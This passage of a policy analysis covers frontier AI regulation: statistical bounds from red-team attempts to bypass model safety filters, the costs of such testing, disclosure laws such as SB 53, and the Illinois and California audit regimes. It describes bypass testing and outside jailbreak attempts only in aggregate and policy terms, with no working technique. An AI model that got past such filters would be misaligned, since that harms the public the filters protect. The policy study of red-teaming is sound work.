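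After 3,000 failed attacks, the developer could therefore put the upper bound at 0.1%. It would need about 120 failed attacks for a bound of 2.5%, and about 6,000 for the 0.05% that a limit of 1 in 100,000 would require in this example. A single success would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If one of 120 attacks worked, the bound would be about 4%, and the developer could no longer show that the model met the limit.

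Each trial has to represent everything one real attacker would do. If a determined attacker would keep trying for 40 hours, 6,000 trials would take 240,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $24 million. A leading developer could afford this, but it would struggle to find enough skilled people. Automated attacks are much cheaper, though they could miss a method a person would think of.

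The trials must also be independent. If a tester sends 3,000 variations of one trick, the result is closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so a developer also has to show that it would quickly notice and repair a bypass that uses a new method.

Even perfect test results help estimate only one of the four numbers. If the chance that the help leads to an attack were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would rise to 20 deaths a year with the same filters. Developers have no special knowledge of how many terrorists there are or how often they fail. A regulator could work with intelligence agencies to publish standard values for those numbers, and require developers to prove only the part they control. The values would be rough, but the regulator could compare companies' results because they would all use the same ones.

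### Objections to requiring proof

People have not agreed on how much AI risk is acceptable, so critics can fairly ask where a limit of 5 deaths would come from. It would have to be a political choice, like the limits governments set for other dangers. If governments don't set a limit, each company implicitly sets its own when it releases a model. People who disagree about the number could still agree that some releases are unacceptable, such as a model that beats biologists on every test and has no filters. The disagreement matters more for the example model, which could be released with a bypass rate of 25% if the limit were ten times higher.

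A harder objection is that the methods for assessing risk aren't good enough. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged them too undeveloped for good quantitative risk analysis. Tests have improved a lot since then, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) still found that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depended on prerequisites that the framework left unstated.

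Supporters can reply that a developer who can't measure the risk has no basis for calling it acceptable. This is right, but if a regulator applied that principle strictly, no developer could release a frontier model until methods for measuring risk improved. Some supporters would welcome that, while others would have to accept rougher evidence at first, such as cautious upper bounds, and tighten the requirements over time. Either position is defensible, but a law should specify which one it adopts.

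Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

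AI developers would face the same temptation with a product they have already decided to launch. The best protection is a reviewer who tries to disprove the developer's argument as well as reading it, for example by independently trying to bypass the filters. It would also help to require developers to state in advance what would undermine their claim, as the EU Code does. Neither measure would help much unless the reviewer could refuse approval.

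A regulator could review every covered model with about 20 full-time reviewers if companies released 30 such models a year and each review took five people six weeks. Qualified reviewers are scarce, however, and AI companies could pay them much more.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's methods for testing models' hacking ability. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal is meant to improve the existing voluntary framework, but a compulsory approval system could use the same people.

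Under the FRONTIER Act, assessments wouldn't become compulsory until a year after the government had licensed an assessor with room for a client, and Congress would get a yearly report on the assessors' capacity and independence. The delay would avoid penalizing companies for an assessor shortage they didn't cause, but it would postpone the duty indefinitely if no assessor qualified. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, California has enacted two laws on AI audits and independent assessments. These laws could increase the supply of assessors.

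Large companies can also pay for proof more easily than new competitors can. A $24 million test program is a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. It would be better to apply the rule only to the most capable models and let the government pay for some of the testing. Small companies shouldn't be exempt, because a start-up's model could be just as dangerous.

Incumbents might also influence the standards. Warner's bill, for example, would give technical experts from AI companies seats on the board that decides which abilities count as dangerous. These experts know the technology best, and the bill would bar them from votes that directly and materially benefit their employers. But the companies could still gain from standards that suit how they already work.

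Finally, delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose that the example model would save 1,200 lives a year by giving better medical advice, and that the expected harm from biological misuse is only 2 deaths a year. A month's delay would mean 100 more deaths from worse medical advice. On those numbers, delaying release for another month of tests would be a mistake. If the attack might instead kill 10 million people, the expected harm would be 2,000 deaths a year, and a month spent halving the chance of bypass would save about 1,000 lives in the first year. The case for requiring proof is therefore much stronger for risks like pandemics than for smaller disasters.

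### Designs between disclosure and full approval

A law could require full proof only from developers whose models might have dangerous capabilities. Other developers could submit a short inability argument, which takes much less work to prepare and review. Wasil and colleagues intend their approach only for advanced, high-risk systems. The law would have to cover models with inconclusive test results, like Claude Opus 4, as well as those with a confirmed dangerous capability.

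Another option is a notice period during which a regulator may object, as with American drug trials. American companies planning a large merger also usually have to wait 30 days, and officials can ask for more information or go to court to stop the deal. An AI developer could submit its safety case 30 days before release and release the model if the regulator did not respond. Most releases would face a short, predictable wait.

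Combining the notice period in Warner's bill with the power to intervene in Obernolte's would produce something close to the merger system, since neither bill has both. But if the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous in order to object, it would again have to allow release when the evidence was unclear. A law could avoid this by letting the regulator object because the developer's case has a gap, such as no evidence about how long it would take to find the next bypass. The developer could then fill the gap and resubmit, or appeal if it thought the objection was unreasonable.

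A regulator could also approve a release in stages. If the developer first offered the example model only to vetted organizations, misuse attempts might fall from 200 a year to 2. Even if each attempt had a 10% chance of bypassing the filters, the expected harm would be 0.2 deaths a year, well below the limit of 5. The developer could use this period to find errors and test its monitoring. But vetted customers rarely behave like attackers, so months without an incident would not show that the filters were ready for the public. The developer would still have to prove their readiness separately before the wider release.

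## The case for disclosure backed by independent checks

A rule that requires proof of acceptable risk has to specify what counts as proof, and supporters of disclosure doubt that anybody knows enough yet to do this well. They would first make developers reveal what they know about their models and have independent reviewers check it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called this approach "trust but verify". Under it, lawmakers trust developers to design their own precautions because developers understand the technology best, but verify developers' claims because developers profit from the technology.

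Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 draws extensively on the report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But it leaves out the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, so California adopted more of the report's approach to disclosure than of its approach to independent verification.

### The evidence dilemma

The argument for disclosure starts from the *evidence dilemma*, a term from the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on weak evidence may be useless or entrench bad practice. But if lawmakers wait for strong evidence, the rules may come too late to prevent serious harm.

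SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) noted that its small version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

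The early internet shows the danger of waiting. Researchers had warned about its weak security for years before 1988, when a student's runaway program infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the weaknesses in place. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was very hard to change.

Bommasani and colleagues propose passing laws that produce evidence through published risk assessments, outside testing and incident reports. If a test turns out to be useless, a developer can replace it and explain why. A licensing authority that wrote the same test into its rules might keep approving dangerous models and rejecting safe ones until the rules changed.

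Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on these grounds in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*. They call it a "critical first step" and expect stronger laws to follow. They also say it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, which somewhat overstates the law's effect, since no state agency routinely tests the models. The report itself urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

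When harm is irreversible, as in a pandemic, regulating too late is worse than regulating too early, because a legislature can repeal a premature rule. Disclosure laws can also entrench bad practice. In 1966, the United States began requiring cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording in place of something stronger. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. Congress could repeat this mistake if it copied SB 53 into federal law and barred states from going further.

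### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, regardless of each model's properties. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some amount. They estimate that the United States has only five to ten such companies. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way because financial products change too fast for rules about each one.

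A spending threshold would avoid some awkward questions about how to measure training, such as whether to count the computation one model uses to write another's training data, or how to treat a model that designs a successor needing far less computation to train. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under a computation threshold. A spending threshold would also cover well-funded start-ups with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

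Some risks aren't specific to any one model either, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a spy stealing research secrets. Many safeguards also depend on the company. In the earlier example, the four days Company A took to fix a new bypass reflected its staff and procedures as much as its model.

But a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and Anthropic's doubt was about a particular model, Claude Opus 4. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow some requirements for individual models within a broader set of rules for the company. They also acknowledge that their approach is compatible with lenient or strict duties, so it doesn't by itself favor disclosure over proof. They argue for disclosure because they think the chief task of regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

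### Preparing society for safeguards to fail

Another argument against relying on release rules is that capable models will spread anyway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor a broad range of defenses and say the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on leading models gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. An attacker who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could therefore improve the screening of DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Those measures would work whichever model the attacker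 used. To defend against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing to reach hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies.

Disclosure helps with this work because a hospital or a DNA supplier can prepare better if it knows what new models can do. But a few months' delay is also more valuable when people use it to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time. Resilience is therefore a weak reason to let developers release models with poor safeguards.

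Governments also can't assume that somebody will pay for resilience. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The costs of preparing fall on a few organizations while the benefits spread widely, so each organization has a reason to do too little. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work, which needs new funding and cooperation among many agencies.

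### How publishing a claim could make a model safer

Suppose a developer publicly claims that a skilled team would need at least 200 hours to find a general way past its filters. Under a disclosure regime, that claim should reduce risk in several steps.

The first effect comes before publication, because a company that knows others will read its claim has a reason to test the filters and fix embarrassing weaknesses. Major developers had a lot of room to improve in 2024, when their average score for openness about how they reduce risks was 31% on an index that Bommasani and colleagues cite. But if nobody outside the company can check the number of hours, it can save money by guessing the number, or by writing only that its filters are "robust".

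Disclosure lets researchers, journalists, customers and competitors examine a company's claims. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies with good safeguards gain a better reputation and face fewer lawsuits. Outsiders can attack the filters on a public model, as FAR.AI did, although many companies' terms of service forbid it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a *safe harbor*, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea.

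Even with that protection, outsiders couldn't test how well a company vets its customers or what its model can do with the safeguards removed. If readers can't tell a careful company's claims from a careless one's, the careful company gets little reward for its extra work.

Employees can fill some of the gap. If the company's testers broke the filters in 40 hours, one of them could report that the published figure is false. Bommasani and colleagues warned that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, and that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 largely solved that problem for large developers by making their frameworks binding. But employees can reveal only what somebody in the company knows, so they would have no damaging result to report if the company never tested its filters for 200 hours.

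If the false claim comes to light, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Legislators can also use many such disclosures and incidents to write stricter laws. Without outside checks, however, they would be relying on the companies' own record. ExxonMobil told the public that projections of global warming were uncertain, while its own scientists predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco that "transparency alone is insufficient", though they don't accuse AI companies of similar motives.

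New laws also take time. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues accept that society has only a fraction of that time to regulate AI. A developer that releases a flagship model every three months would release 36 in nine years.

### Whether penalties can replace trust

Critics complain that disclosure means taking developers' claims about their safeguards on trust. Supporters can reply that the law makes false claims punishable. This improves on voluntary promises, since a developer now risks a penalty if it advertises that its safeguards take 200 hours to break after its own testers broke them in 40.

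How well a penalty deters false claims depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that testing and repairing the filters properly would delay a release by a month and cost the company $50 million. If a false claim has a 10% chance of leading to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh that cost. If outside checks raised the chance to 90%, about $56 million would be enough. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws add to the company's risk, but they also depend on somebody discovering the truth.

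ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the law may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. Vague claims are also hard to prove false, and a penalty for lying can't stop a company that openly admits its safeguards are weak.

Disclosure has a legal advantage in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule isn't too burdensome. A duty to publish how many hours a test lasted fits that description better than a duty to argue publicly that a risk is acceptable. The First Amendment problem would be smaller if the company made its argument confidentially to a regulator, as it does under the EU Code.

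### What the Illinois audit will check

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, largely follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. New York's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

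The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor's report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

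According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but has to follow the developer's confidentiality rules. With that access, an auditor could settle disputes that outsiders can't. For example, an auditor at OpenAI could have read the internal records on GPT-5.3-Codex and reported whether the company had left out safeguards that its framework required. But the report might have come too late, because an annual audit could take place months after a release, when the developer has already replaced the model.

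Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "compliance audit", which is an important limit. The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, and the law lets the company write its own framework. An audit of safety would instead measure how well the safeguards work and compare the remaining risk with a common limit. The two kinds of audit would ask different questions about Company A and Company B, which have identical models and patched the same bypass:

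| Question | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Did it keep its own promise? | Yes, it knows of no remaining general bypass | No, it promised 200 hours and testers needed 40 |
| How long would the next bypass take to find? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is the remaining risk below a common limit? | Unknown | Unknown |

A compliance audit answers only the first question. Company A would get the better report, although its model is no safer than Company B's.

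The problem would remain even if companies wrote their limits as precise probabilities. Let *r* be a model's actual risk, *L* the company's own limit and *A* the highest risk the public should accept. At best, a compliance audit shows that *r* ≤ *L*. This establishes that the risk is acceptable (*r* ≤ *A*) only if somebody has also shown that *L* ≤ *A*. Suppose the company's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year and the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000. A model with a risk of 1 in 2,000 would pass the audit even though its risk is 50 times the acceptable maximum.

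Most frameworks don't state a probability, so an auditor often couldn't show even that *r* ≤ *L*. The auditor could still confirm that the company ran the promised tests and that the right executive approved the results. These checks are useful because a company that ignores its own procedures is unlikely to manage risk well, but they don't show that the procedures are good enough. The EU Code's outside evaluators come closer to auditing safety because they test the model and its safeguards directly.

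### Private verifiers and who pays them

California considered giving private checkers a much larger role before it settled on a modest one. As of March 2025, its bill SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models. Developers would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm their certified models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

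The policy writer Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as organizations, has supported a similar exchange of private oversight for legal protection. *Liability for misuse of models* explains that Ball meant the exchange to be temporary and did not intend it to protect a developer that lost control of its model. The exchange is attractive because companies would volunteer for strict oversight if they got something valuable in return. But if certifiers competed for customers, a company could choose the most lenient one, and victims of a disaster would lose their right to sue because that certifier had approved the model.

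A later version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, distinguished compliance from safety. A state commission would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and a separate "advanced safety standard", which would have included criteria for a model's safety, reliability and security in operation.

Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026, without the immunity or the two standards. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. By 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may also test models, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the recognized standards counts as relevant evidence but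 doesn't decide the case.

California might therefore have qualified verifiers with few customers. Those customers could come from Illinois, where mandatory audits begin in the same month as California's deadline.

In both states, the developer pays the verifier. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but a verifier that writes a harsh report could still lose next year's contract. A two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and other economists ran with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

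Illinois could borrow this design. Its emergency agency may already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act, so the legislature could also let it collect audit fees and assign the auditors itself. Finding enough independent auditors would still be hard. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California agency that receives incident reports.

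A verifier also needs something to lose if it does bad work. SB 813 requires the state to create procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that take into account problems such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. The law doesn't make a verifier pay for a disaster it failed to foresee. Full liability might drive most firms out of the market, because an audit fee would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars in damage a model could do. A more workable rule would hold verifiers liable if they misreport what they tested or test carelessly, but not for every successful attack on a model they examined.

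Safety audits also work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations to measure a company against, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive. ARI (2026) proposes holding every large developer's framework to minimum federal standards. If those standards only listed the topics a framework must cover, Company A could still pass with its lenient limit. If they set a minimum time for which filters must withstand skilled attackers, an auditor could fail Company A for weak safeguards, even if it had described them honestly.
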